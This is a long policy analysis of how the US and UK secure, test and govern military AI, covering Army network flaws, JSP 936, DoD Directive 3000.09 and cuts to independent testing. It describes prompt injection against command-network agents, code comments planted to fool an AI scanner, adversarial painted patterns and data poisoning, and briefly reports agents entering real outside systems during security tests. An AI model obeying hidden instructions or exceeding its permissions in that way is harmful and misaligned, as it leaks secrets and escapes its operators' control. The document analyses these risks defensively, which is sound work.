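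The project should catch many flaws like those Chiulli counted in 2025 before soldiers depend on the software. It can't by itself catch the open access he found, because that flaw lay in how the Army and its contractors had put the platform together. A hostile supplier could also target the AI scanner with code comments designed to make it label a dangerous function as harmless, so the Army needs other checks that don't use a language model.

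### The rules written for AI

The Defense Department has adapted its general cybersecurity procedure to AI rather than creating a separate approval. Its guide (DoD, 2025), now in a second version dated 14 July 2025, covers how to tailor cybersecurity risk management to AI systems in line with the department's existing instruction on the Risk Management Framework. The advantage is that AI systems are not exempt from basics such as access control. The disadvantage is that the framework's central decision is still an official's judgement about a particular system at a particular time.

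The department announced a more continuous process, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, on 24 September 2025, 19 days after Chiulli signed his memo. The Department of War (2025) promises "real-time cyber defense at operational speed". The construct has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations), and its principles include automation and continuous monitoring, according to Executive Gov. Designers have to make a system resilient from the outset, which is the idea behind secure by design. The construct covers all the department's systems, so it improves AI security only if the monitoring includes the behaviour of models as well as the state of the network. The Army's four continuously approved platforms are an example of the same approach, but they are few for a service that once ran more than 42 separate networks.

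Congress added requirements specific to AI in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 gave the department 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a policy on the security of its AI and machine-learning systems. The policy must address threats such as model tampering, attacks through suppliers, and hostile instructions in a model's input. Section 1513 directs the department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for companies that build or host its AI, and to write those requirements into its procurement rules. These requirements could address flaws that an Army scanner cannot detect, such as poor protection of a model's weights at the company that trained it.

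A recent intrusion shows why monitoring has to continue after approval. In December 2026, *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) described a reported data breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform. The department has a 2027 deadline for zero trust, an approach in which a network checks every request for access, even from users who are already inside. Experts told Bernstein that zero trust keeps changing and is never finished. In September 2025, NGC2 let every user open every file, which is nearly the opposite of zero trust.

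### Hostile instructions and excessive permissions

Language-model agents make access control more urgent because they act on what they read. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a document as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the document's text. An enemy can therefore hide an instruction in a captured report, a web page or an intercepted message, such as one telling the agent to leave a certain bridge out of its summary. This technique, called prompt injection, doesn't require the enemy to break into any system.

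The harm a hidden instruction can cause depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If the agent can only read reports and write a summary, the instruction can distort the summary. If it can also open classified files and send messages, the instruction could make it send those files to someone who shouldn't have them. On the NGC2 prototype of September 2025, an agent running under a soldier's account would have had access to everything on the platform, with no log of what it did. The Army put Anduril in charge of the shared data layer in June 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). The layer makes information easier to use across applications, but it could also carry a hostile document to every agent that reads from it.

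Cyber defence is an especially difficult case because AI agents need wide access to find intruders, and they must also read logs and files that those intruders may have written. An intruder could use these to place text aimed at the agents. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reports that an Army task force has "mapped out" a complete cyber protection team of agents, including network analysts.

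The safest remedy is to remove permissions that the task doesn't require. The agent that summarises reports can have its own account, which can read only the reports for that operation and can't send messages. Ordinary software outside the model can then block any action that isn't on a fixed list, however persuasive the hidden text was. A person can approve the remaining risky actions, although someone who approves hundreds a day may stop reading them. These limits make agents less useful, since much of their appeal is that they can find sources and tools nobody chose in advance. The limits also can't prevent a false summary, because the agent is allowed to write summaries.

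### What a 2026 proposal would measure

Starting in July 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents had entered real outside systems during security tests. Richard and colleagues cite that month's disclosures as a sign that testing remains largely improvised. They conclude that current evidence can't support a broad claim that an agent is safe for military command. Based on a review of 240 documented testing practices, they propose ten narrower kinds of claim that testers might be able to support as methods improve.

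Three of these concern whether testers can specify what the agent should do. The agent needs a bounded mission, limits that software can enforce while it runs, and a standard of correctness for its whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of sources it consults, tools it uses and tasks it hands to other agents. The last matters a great deal for security because an agent that reads a poisoned document might write a perfect summary and also send a secret file to an outsider. A tester who checked only the summary would miss the leak.

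Another three claims concern stability, which is roughly whether testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, find its cause and correct it. The same agent can behave differently when it repeats a task, and small error rates add up over a long task. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, an agent will complete a 50-step task without error only about 61 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Testers therefore have to repeat whole tasks and report how much the results vary. The remaining four claims cover groups of agents, including the connections between them, how an error spreads, and behaviour that appears only when they work together.

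An agent that passes every such test may still be vulnerable. If it resists a hidden instruction in all of 100 test runs, its true failure rate could still be 3 percent, since an agent that fails that often would pass all 100 runs about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, an enemy who planted 100 documents with hidden instructions could expect about three successes, and might need only one. The calculation also assumes that the enemy uses the same tricks as the testers, whereas a real enemy would look for instructions the testers had not thought of.

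Richard and colleagues do not fully assess whether people can supervise the agents. That would require experiments with human operators, which their review did not cover. They acknowledge this omission, but it is a large one for a command network because the operator is often the last safeguard when an agent has followed a hidden instruction.

They also propose that evidence should expire under conditions set in advance, with a named owner for any remaining uncertainty. On NGC2, these conditions could include a new data source or wider permissions. The agent would then lose its approval for the affected task until testers had repeated the relevant trials, but it could continue its other tasks. This would suit a network that changes every few weeks better than a three-year approval, but only if the Army can run the trials about as quickly as its contractors change the software.

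## The United Kingdom's directive on dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence put security, training, purchasing and assurance for AI into one directive, *JSP 936 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is a rulebook for the whole ministry, including the armed forces. The US Defense Department, by contrast, secures AI mainly by extending its existing cybersecurity rules.

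The directive covers nearly all the AI that the ministry develops or buys for defence. Its examples include software that recognises objects in surveillance images, tools that suggest courses of action to a commander, learning algorithms in autonomous systems, and language models for personnel work. It excludes search engines and predictive text, and also office assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot when their output carries little risk.

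The directive applies to systems at any level of autonomy, from a tool that only advises an analyst to a drone that chooses its own route. A project team can therefore start work without waiting for governments to agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Teams must still bear in mind that more autonomy usually leaves less room for human decisions.

The ministry declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems, which leaves wide discretion to whoever judges each case. It thinks compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does. It accepts that some ideas might be impossible to carry out responsibly, but considers it much more likely that a team could find a way.

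A risk's rating determines who can approve it. The command or agency running a project can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

The rating reflects residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. This is a weakness when the safeguard is a person. A team could assume, without testing its operators, that they will catch the model's errors, and so give the system a lower rating. The decision would then go to someone less senior. Patriot's developers similarly assumed that their crews would catch the system's errors.

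### Compulsory and recommended duties

In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice that teams ought to follow as far as they can. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state". A team that can't meet a requirement, even a compulsory one, may adapt it, provided the team assesses and manages the extra risk.

In paragraphs 129 to 131, the directive calls user training "critical" and says it is "essential" that courses include unusual cases that force people back to working without the AI. It uses neither "must" nor "should" in either statement, which makes them weaker than they first appear. The directive says that instructors deciding what a course has to cover should consider whether users need to calibrate their trust in the system under different conditions. They should also consider training in which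 people and AI learn from each other. If they choose this, the ministry must have separate assurance for each team's behaviour.

The rules on staff competence (182 to 186) are firmer. Organisations must train and supervise all staff until they are competent, and must bring in outside help where they lack expertise. However, the directive only recommends analysing which skills each role needs, and the ministry had no set competency profiles for AI roles at the time of publication. A unit therefore has to train its drone analysts until they are competent but doesn't strictly have to define competence. It could teach and test them only on the software's menus and report that it had complied.

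Most of the security duties (195 to 197) are compulsory. The ministry requires AI, like its other information systems, to be secure by design. Teams must look for risks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, as early as practicable. Their analysis must cover conventional intrusions, inputs meant to mislead the model, and the security of the training data. After that, they should keep monitoring and hardening the system. Checking whether operators trust the system too much, however, is only recommended.

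For AI from outside suppliers (198 to 204), the ministry must have the same confidence as in AI it builds itself. Teams must make suppliers demonstrate their competence and explain why any third-party software they used hasn't undermined confidence in the result. Records must also show where all training and test data came from. But contract terms only "should consider" access to the data, algorithms and finished models, and a team without that access will struggle to reach the required confidence. Teams should also check whether another country's export controls could stop the ministry from modifying or using what it has bought.

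The last paragraphs (205 to 209) cover assurance. Teams must show how a system behaves outside its operational design domain if it could reasonably be expected to end up there, including when an enemy pushes it there. The assurance effort should match the risk. If a system is so unpredictable or complex that assurance can't reduce the uncertainty to a tolerable level, the ministry must not adopt AI for that purpose.

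The directive also lets a team argue that AI is no riskier than whatever it replaces. For example, if people used to plan vehicle routes, an AI planner should fail no more often than they did. This is a reasonable test for everyday errors, but copies of a model can all make the same mistake, and an enemy who discovers it can trigger it repeatedly.

### An assurance case for an invented drone detector

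To see how these duties fit together, suppose the British Army wants software that spots military trucks in drone video and alerts an analyst, who decides whether to report them.

The Army's main claim is that, in daylight over farmland, at least 95 percent of the vehicles analysts report as military trucks are military trucks, and that analysts report at least 80 percent of the military trucks the drone films. Both figures are supposed to hold even when an enemy is trying to mislead the detector. The claim includes the second figure because analysts could easily meet the first by reporting almost nothing.

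| Sub-claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The detector works over farmland in daylight | A trial with 500 military trucks, on footage kept apart from the training data | It flags 450 of the trucks, and 100 civilian vehicles by mistake |
| Nobody has poisoned the model | Records of the source of every image; a search for hidden triggers | Records complete; no trigger found |
| An intruder can't change alerts unnoticed | An attempted break-in; a check of access limits and logs | The logs record every attempted change |
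| Painted patterns don't defeat the detector | A red team paints lorry roofs and repeats the trial | It still flags 450 trucks, but false alerts rise to 200 |
| Analysts know when to overrule the detector | Trained analysts review the alerts from the first trial | They confirm 432 of the 450 trucks and reject 80 of the 100 civilian vehicles |

The claim holds in ordinary conditions. The analysts report 452 vehicles, of which 432 are military trucks, so 95.6 percent of their reports are correct. Those 432 are 86.4 percent of the 500 trucks.

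Combining the last two rows reveals the gap. Under attack, the model produces 200 false alerts. If the analysts again reject 80 percent of them, 40 civilian lorries get through, and only 432 of 472 reports (91.5 percent) are correct. To stay above 95 percent, the analysts would have to reject 178 of the 200 false alerts (89 percent). Nobody knows whether they can, because the red team attacked the model with no analysts present and the instructors tested the analysts only on ordinary errors. The analysts might do better than usual, since a person can often spot a strange pattern on a roof, or worse if the video is grainy.

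Reasonable readers of the directive could disagree about whether this detector complies. The team could argue that it met its compulsory duties by analysing adversarial inputs and training its staff to a standard, and that the missing test falls under the recommendation about calibrating trust. A strict assessor could reply that assurance must cover enemy action, and that the directive separately requires teams to involve users in testing.

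The officer who owns the risk approves the detector for exercises and for pointing analysts towards footage that deserves a closer look. Rejecting it outright would disregard good evidence about its performance in ordinary conditions and leave analysts with more footage than they can watch. Nobody may use a report that began with the detector to support a strike unless a second source, such as radar or a patrol, confirms the target. The officer also tells the team to rate the risk without assuming that analysts will catch painted lorries. The resulting rating may send the final decision to a higher level.

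To lift the restriction, the team has to show analysts images from the red team's attack, mixed with ordinary ones. Forty attack images would be too few. Assuming independent judgements, analysts whose true rejection rate is 89 percent, right on the borderline, would have about a 17 percent chance of rejecting at least 38 of 40, but less than a 1 percent chance of rejecting at least 190 of 200. Two hundred images might take a few days to prepare and an afternoon to review, a small burden compared with the harm of a strike on a civilian lorry.

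The approval also needs limits on how long it lasts, and these belong in the written plan for maintaining assurance that Kapusta and colleagues recommend. Snow would put the detector outside the conditions of its trial. Retraining could change the mistakes it makes, so the analysts would need to see the new ones too. The directive requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update.

### The first two years

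Each part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees how it governs AI. Each organisation must also submit an annual statement backed by auditable evidence. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first statements made under this structure, which covers 17 organisations, including the Army, the nuclear weapons establishment and a steelmaker. It describes responsible AI in the ministry as being at a "formative stage".

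More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority said they were not yet using AI. These figures don't measure how many operators can recognise a model's errors. The senior officers don't test or certify systems themselves. In some cases they relied on technical experts who helped them alongside their main jobs, which worked for selected projects but won't work for many more. Because the organisations described their own progress, the findings are better evidence of the shortages they admit to than of how well the safeguards work.

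*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the ministry, drew on 15 interviews with officials and companies between August and October 2025. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, produced it with support from Imperial College London. Interviewees said that defence had "pockets of excellence" in assessing the safety and performance of technology in general, but that its AI assurance was "nascent" or "not mature". The sample is small, particularly since the interviews also covered policing and the intelligence agencies. But the criticisms came from people in the public sector, who had less to gain from them than a company selling assurance would.

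The intelligence agencies were further ahead. They had adopted AI early, when few outside firms could test it, so they built their own teams. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, developed a tool called Bailo that stores models with documents describing them. Each document gets a technical review and a policy review. GCHQ has published Bailo for others to use. The armed forces are much larger and more fragmented, and they lack specialists and secure computing, so several interviewees called outside testers "critical".

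Secrecy makes it hard to use outside testers. A testing company often can't see the training data or learn what the system is for, and without that information it can't judge whether the tests resemble real operations. Some work can go only to firms with security clearance. Secrecy between government bodies also keeps one organisation from learning how another solved the same problem. Some officials also distrust outside testing, and one thought a process entirely "outside of Crown control" would be neither desirable nor trustworthy.

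Another objection is that assurance slows everything down. One interviewee told Karner and colleagues that people in defence see it as "standing still and thinking about the problem" and value it less than rushing to deliver. Delay can matter because a new drone may keep its advantage for only a few months before an enemy finds a countermeasure, so a six-month test could use up most of that time. The Ministry of Defence replies that poor assurance can cause delay as well as danger, because commanders who don't know how far to trust a system may hold back one that is ready. Neither side offers figures for how much time assurance takes or saves.

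Interviewees found the directive useful for starting conversations about assurance, but wanted more detail. Some of that detail is in the AI Practitioner's Handbook, which the Defence AI Centre, the ministry's central AI team, published for developers and suppliers. Whittaker explains in *AI and Defence* that the handbook provides templates for a model card, which records what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. A system card records the same information about the whole system and its surroundings. In the drone example, the red team's 200 false alerts would belong on the model card, but the fact that the analysts were untested would appear only on the system card. The handbook's section on law, ethics and governance was still unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

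In June 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined which of the directive's requirements teams would struggle to apply. They found eight areas of difficulty, including how much evidence is enough, how people work with AI, and ethics, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. They regard the directive as a foundation that still needs methods, guidance and capable organisations. Their analysis interprets the text and doesn't count failures in real projects, but it fits what the interviewees said. The ministry committed to reviewing the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. Making trust calibration a "must" would be a small change to the text, but units would then have to find instructors and examples of wrong outputs to teach from.

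### The AI Model Arena

The ministry has moved faster on testing models than on testing people. In November 2025, it announced the AI Model Arena, a platform on which suppliers compete by running their models on defence tasks (Ministry of Defence, 2025). Government Transformation's *MoD launches AI Model Arena to speed up defence procurement* reports that the platform can test up to 100 models at once and scores them on performance, reliability, robustness and security. It went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*.

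In September 2026, the Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* competition invited suppliers to build a system similar to the invented detector, which would detect objects for swarms of autonomous drones operating over land. The ministry planned to judge models on their performance, not on written proposals alone. The first stage was scheduled for 16 September to 11 October. Suppliers who got through would then have until 30 October to work with military users and more realistic data. A third stage of continued joint development would begin in early 2027.

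Such contests are a good way to check suppliers' claims, and they give small companies a chance against large ones. A common test also produces evidence that a team can put straight into an assurance case. But Karner and colleagues point out that contests can't easily test AI once it is part of a larger platform. A drone's camera may vibrate, its processor may be slower than the one in the test, and other drones in the swarm may act on its mistakes. Suppliers that repeatedly enter the same kind of contest may also learn to do well on its data, so the ministry has to keep collecting new footage and inventing new attacks.

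A model's score also cannot establish that operators will use the model well. The second stage brings users and suppliers together, so it is a good time to give users wrong outputs and record which ones they accept. This would add perhaps a day to a stage that lasts over two weeks.

### Assurance as a contract term

A ministry has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. Afterwards, it may have no right to the data it needs for a test, or the supplier may charge extra for it. CETaS (2024), the Turing Institute's security research centre, had already warned that national security bodies buying AI faced opaque supply chains and a lack of robust security testing.

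Goussac and Boulanin (2026), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argue in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* that governments can use procurement to turn broad promises about responsible AI into duties for suppliers. Before inviting bids, a ministry would write testable requirements, such as an acceptable error rate or a minimum level of documentation. The contract would then set out what the supplier has to prove and who is accountable for a failure. The ministry would still need enough expertise of its own to check the supplier's evidence. Goussac and Boulanin found it hard to establish how far governments were already doing this.

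In Britain the question became more pressing in April 2026, when the ministry opened a three-month route for buying software and AI. Contracts worth over £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, notes that the ministry's standard contract terms deal with patents, designs and technical documents but not with training data or model weights. It makes several proposals that bear on assurance:

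- Contracts would give the ministry specified rights over training data, model weights and test data. A neutral third party would hold copies in case the supplier failed or refused access.
- Suppliers would disclose which outside models and components they used, and in which countries the system ran.
- At each stage of a fast contract, the supplier would hand over assurance evidence in proportion to the system's risk.
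- The ministry would set aside money for monitoring and retraining throughout a system's life, and the contract would state in advance what triggers a decision to retrain.
- The ministry could buy testing directly from accredited firms that had no part in building the system.

These terms would close several of the gaps left where the directive says only "should". For example, the team with the drone detector could insist on seeing the training images and would already have a budget for testing analysts after each update.

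They would also cost money, although CSIS doesn't estimate how much. Suppliers will charge more if they have to give up rights, and a small company whose main asset is its model may not bid at all. If a third party holds the model weights, an enemy has another place to steal them from. Upkeep may be the largest expense. If a detector cost £2 million to buy and £400,000 a year to monitor, test and retrain (invented figures), upkeep would come to £3.2 million over eight years. A minister comparing two bids might prefer the one that left out upkeep, even though the Army would have to pay for the work later or go without it.

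Find a Tender, the British government's site for contract notices, lists £17.5 million for outside technical support to the Defence AI Centre. Assurance accounts for only part of that sum, which also covers generative AI and other programmes. The figure suggests that the ministry already pays outsiders for expertise it can't supply itself. Buying more testing would increase competition for the same specialists.

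The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI advises governments and engineers, while the British directive binds the ministry's staff. Both stress the operational design domain and continued monitoring. The directive is stricter about enemy deception, which the white paper largely left for later. The white paper is more direct about updates. It notes that armed forces will need to change models faster than they can repeat a full qualification, and calls for a formal way to trade safety against operational tempo. In response, CSIS proposes a quicker route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data for the same conditions. New conditions or a new model design would still require full qualification. Even the quicker route would have to include tests on the red team's images, because retraining could make the drone detector easier to fool with a painted roof.

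Contracts can restrict the buyer as well as the supplier. The law firm Hogan Lovells uses a fictional case to show how a supplier's limits on the use of its AI can conflict with a military customer's needs during an operation. This problem became real in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. An assurance case also depends on such limits. If a supplier can withdraw a model or change its safeguards mid-operation, the analysts may end up using an untested system. CSIS therefore wants contracts to set a minimum notice period for any such change.

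## The US directive on autonomy in weapons

DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known set of rules on autonomy, covers only weapons, unlike the British directive. Its most demanding rules apply only to weapons that can choose their own targets. The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023, expanding it from 15 pages to 24. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the revision added a flow chart and a working group to help officials through the review process, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

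### Definitions and duties

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find possible targets, rank them, show them to the operator and steer itself to the chosen one. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. The directive also defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which selects its own targets while a person watches and can stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

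Most of the directive's duties apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The armed services must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, protect it from tampering and cyber attack, and monitor it in service for changes that call for new tests. The definition of "failure" lists jamming, decoys and infiltration of the supply chain alongside coding errors and human mistakes, so a service must consider what an enemy might do to a weapon before claiming that it is reliable. The weapon's interface must make clear to trained operators which actions they must perform and which the weapon will perform itself.

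The directive's training duties are firmer than Britain's. The services must certify that operators have learned what the weapon can do and how to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must also make sure that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limitations, including those that enemy action could cause. The rule would have required the analysts in the invented British assurance case to learn about painted lorries, if their detector was part of a weapon. But the directive sets no pass mark, so a service could comply by giving a lecture even where operators needed a test that included wrong outputs.

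The directive also does not define "appropriate levels" of judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that in 2016 US diplomats called this vagueness deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. That flexibility is sensible for a commander, but it gives an assessor little to check.

### Senior review and its exemptions

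Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Before development, the officials check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look for results, such as a demonstration that the training and interface let people exercise judgement, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

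The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. An approval lapses if the weapon's algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change beyond what the officials approved. Richard and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI agents.

The directive exempts several kinds of weapons from senior review: semi-autonomous weapons; supervised autonomous weapons that defend drones, crewed vehicles or occupied bases against materiel targets such as incoming missiles; and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. It does not apply at all to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions or anything that isn't a weapon system.

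| System | Directive's testing, security and training duties | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only targets an operator has selected | Yes | No |
| Supervised missile defence of an occupied base | Yes | No |
| Drone that selects and attacks targets unless an operator stops it | Yes | Yes, twice |
| Headquarters software that recommends targets | Probably not | No |
| AI agent that attacks computer networks | No | No |

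A new system with the same role as Patriot would probably fall in the second row. The exemption makes sense because a missile may arrive before anyone can approve a shot, but it lets a type of weapon that has killed friendly aircrew go without the most senior scrutiny.

### One drone under two labels

Anduril's Altius drone could fall in the first or third row. According to Just Security, the Altius can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks with other drones. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack.

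Suppose the Army buys such a drone with a setting that requires an operator to approve every target. The drone is semi-autonomous, so the programme office documents that classification, runs the tests, certifies the operators and skips the senior review. An engineer then changes the setting so that the drone attacks after ten seconds unless the operator cancels. It has the same camera and recognition model, but it is now an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Because it attacks enemy forces and doesn't defend a base or vehicle, it needs both rounds of senior approval.

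The directive is unclear on whether senior review is required if the Army buys a drone with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes but intends to use only the semi-autonomous one. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select targets by itself and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that is *intended* to leave the selection to a person, so this drone fits both definitions. One paragraph requires senior review for weapons with both modes, but the exemption and the flow chart depend on how the department intends to use the weapon. A commander who later wanted to switch to the autonomous mode in the field would need specific approval.

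An enemy's actions can also make it unclear whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous, even if its software hasn't changed. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that it spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the operator selected or have started selecting targets themselves.

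Testers need to find out much the same thing under either label. If 5 of every 100 targets the drone identifies are wrong, four wrong attacks go ahead whether an approving operator rejects one of the five or a supervising operator cancels one. Only the arrangement with a supervising operator has to go to senior officials.

A programme manager who wants to move quickly therefore has a reason to argue for the semi-autonomous label, and Just Security warns that contractors will often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. The incentive also encourages programmes to keep a person's approval in the system, since that is the surest way to earn the label. But an approval button satisfies the definition even if the operator has no time to look at the picture.

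Outsiders cannot easily tell how often programmes avoid review by arguing that a weapon is exempt. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 congressional research report, which said that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. Officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons after the revision, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The lack of known reviews could mean that no programme had built a weapon that needed one, or that programmes had avoided review by classifying their weapons as exempt.

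In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive to the defence committees, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. A weapon classed as semi-autonomous needs no waiver, so these reports won't show when that classification is doubtful.

### Software that recommends targets

The directive covers a model that finds and ranks targets when the model is built into an armed drone, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes those functions. If the same model runs on a headquarters network and sends its suggestions to an officer, it is a decision-support system, and the directive probably does not cover it. The directive does not settle the question, however, and a lawyer could argue that targeting software is part of the weapon it serves, because the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms counts a weapon's related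 equipment as part of the weapon system.

A model might pick out a building in satellite images as an enemy command post. If an officer approves the target within seconds and a howitzer crew fires an unguided shell at it, the directive may not apply to any part of the attack, even though the AI influenced the choice of target more than the software in many guided missiles would. The model's operators could go without the certified training on enemy deception that a missile's operators must have.

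Just Security raises a similar problem with AI agents that plan, test and carry out actions over several steps, because it is unclear which of the directive's categories they fit. The directive explicitly excludes cyber agents. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive.

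### The rewrite ordered in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. As of early December, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version, though the Pentagon could have issued an update without announcing it.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth about the short deadline. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or targeting recommendations from decision-support systems. He also asked how the department would stop an enemy from manipulating a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident, after which the United States could lose access to an ally's bases. He thus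 brought security and advisory software into the debate, but the White House had asked only for the directive to be updated, not for it to cover more.

A Senate committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill goes further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write the existing review process into law and require systems to record the data and logic behind their target selection. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could have helped Patriot crews before 2003.

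### Whether general rules fill the gap

Targeting software outside the directive is still subject to the department's general rules. DoD Manual 5000.101 covers the testing of AI-enabled systems, the software needs an authority to operate, and a commander who acts on its advice remains bound by the law of armed conflict. Congress has also required a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the department uses, according to LawAI. The White House memorandum requires all AI for national security to be reliable, robust and controllable. It ordered standard testing methods and an AI training curriculum within 120 days.

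This is better than the directive in one respect, because the duties apply without anyone first having to decide whether the software is a weapon. But general rules protect soldiers only if someone has the time and independence to check compliance, and the Pentagon has cut the office best placed to do that.

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, is meant to judge whether new weapons work, independently of the armed services. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff, saying that redundant work was slowing weapons delivery and that the change would save $300 million a year (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office*, 2025). Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the order cut authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days.

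The office then removed 90 of the 173 programmes on its oversight list, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), which draws on an audit by GAO. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2025), lawmakers instead counted nearly 100 removals from a list of 251. Some removals were harmless, since the programmes had been cancelled or merged. Even so, on GAO's figures, the number of programmes per civilian post doubled from about 1.4 (173 ÷ 126) to 2.8 (83 ÷ 30). Staff also told GAO that the office had lost expertise in electronic warfare, which testers need to judge whether jamming could defeat a drone.

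The directive requires the services to test a weapon whether or not DOT&E oversees it, but without DOT&E there is no outside check on a service that wants its own weapon approved. This matters most for equipment bought by fast routes, where targeting software could be used in combat on the strength of the buying service's own tests. By February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one such route, although Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this oversight. DOT&E staff warned that the services could use fast routes to avoid tests required by law. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) asks whether Congress needs to explicitly require DOT&E to oversee these programmes.

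Outsiders can also see less of the Pentagon's weapons testing. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that DOT&E took all its public reports off its website. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has archived copies (POGO), but the archive covers only past findings.

The work is likely to grow. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command that will combine its scattered drone efforts and start operating by October 2027. The Senate draft would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that autonomous systems work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds in the same year. Bringing decision-support software under the directive would therefore achieve little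 unless Congress also paid for people to test it.

### Britain's refusal to define autonomous weapons

Britain has avoided arguments at home over classification by not adopting an operational definition of autonomous weapons. A House of Lords committee criticised this in its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*. Its members were surprised by the lack of a definition and thought a lasting one could be written. They argued that it would help Britain make policy and take a full part in international talks.

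The government again refused to adopt a definition in its reply of February 2024. It had told the committee that such terms had acquired meanings beyond their literal ones, and that a narrow definition could soon become outdated and hinder international discussions. It also objected that many people who want a definition see it as the starting point for a treaty banning some systems, and it opposed such a treaty. The treaty dispute therefore helped keep a definition out of domestic policy, where officials could have used one just to decide which systems need extra checks.

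The British Ministry of Defence used to define an autonomous system as one capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction. No weapon in service came close, so the ministry could say that it had no autonomous weapons while other governments used the term for existing systems. Today's language models come much closer to meeting that definition, and most of them are unrelated to weapons. The government was right that definitions become outdated, but without one, Parliament cannot easily check the government's promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons.

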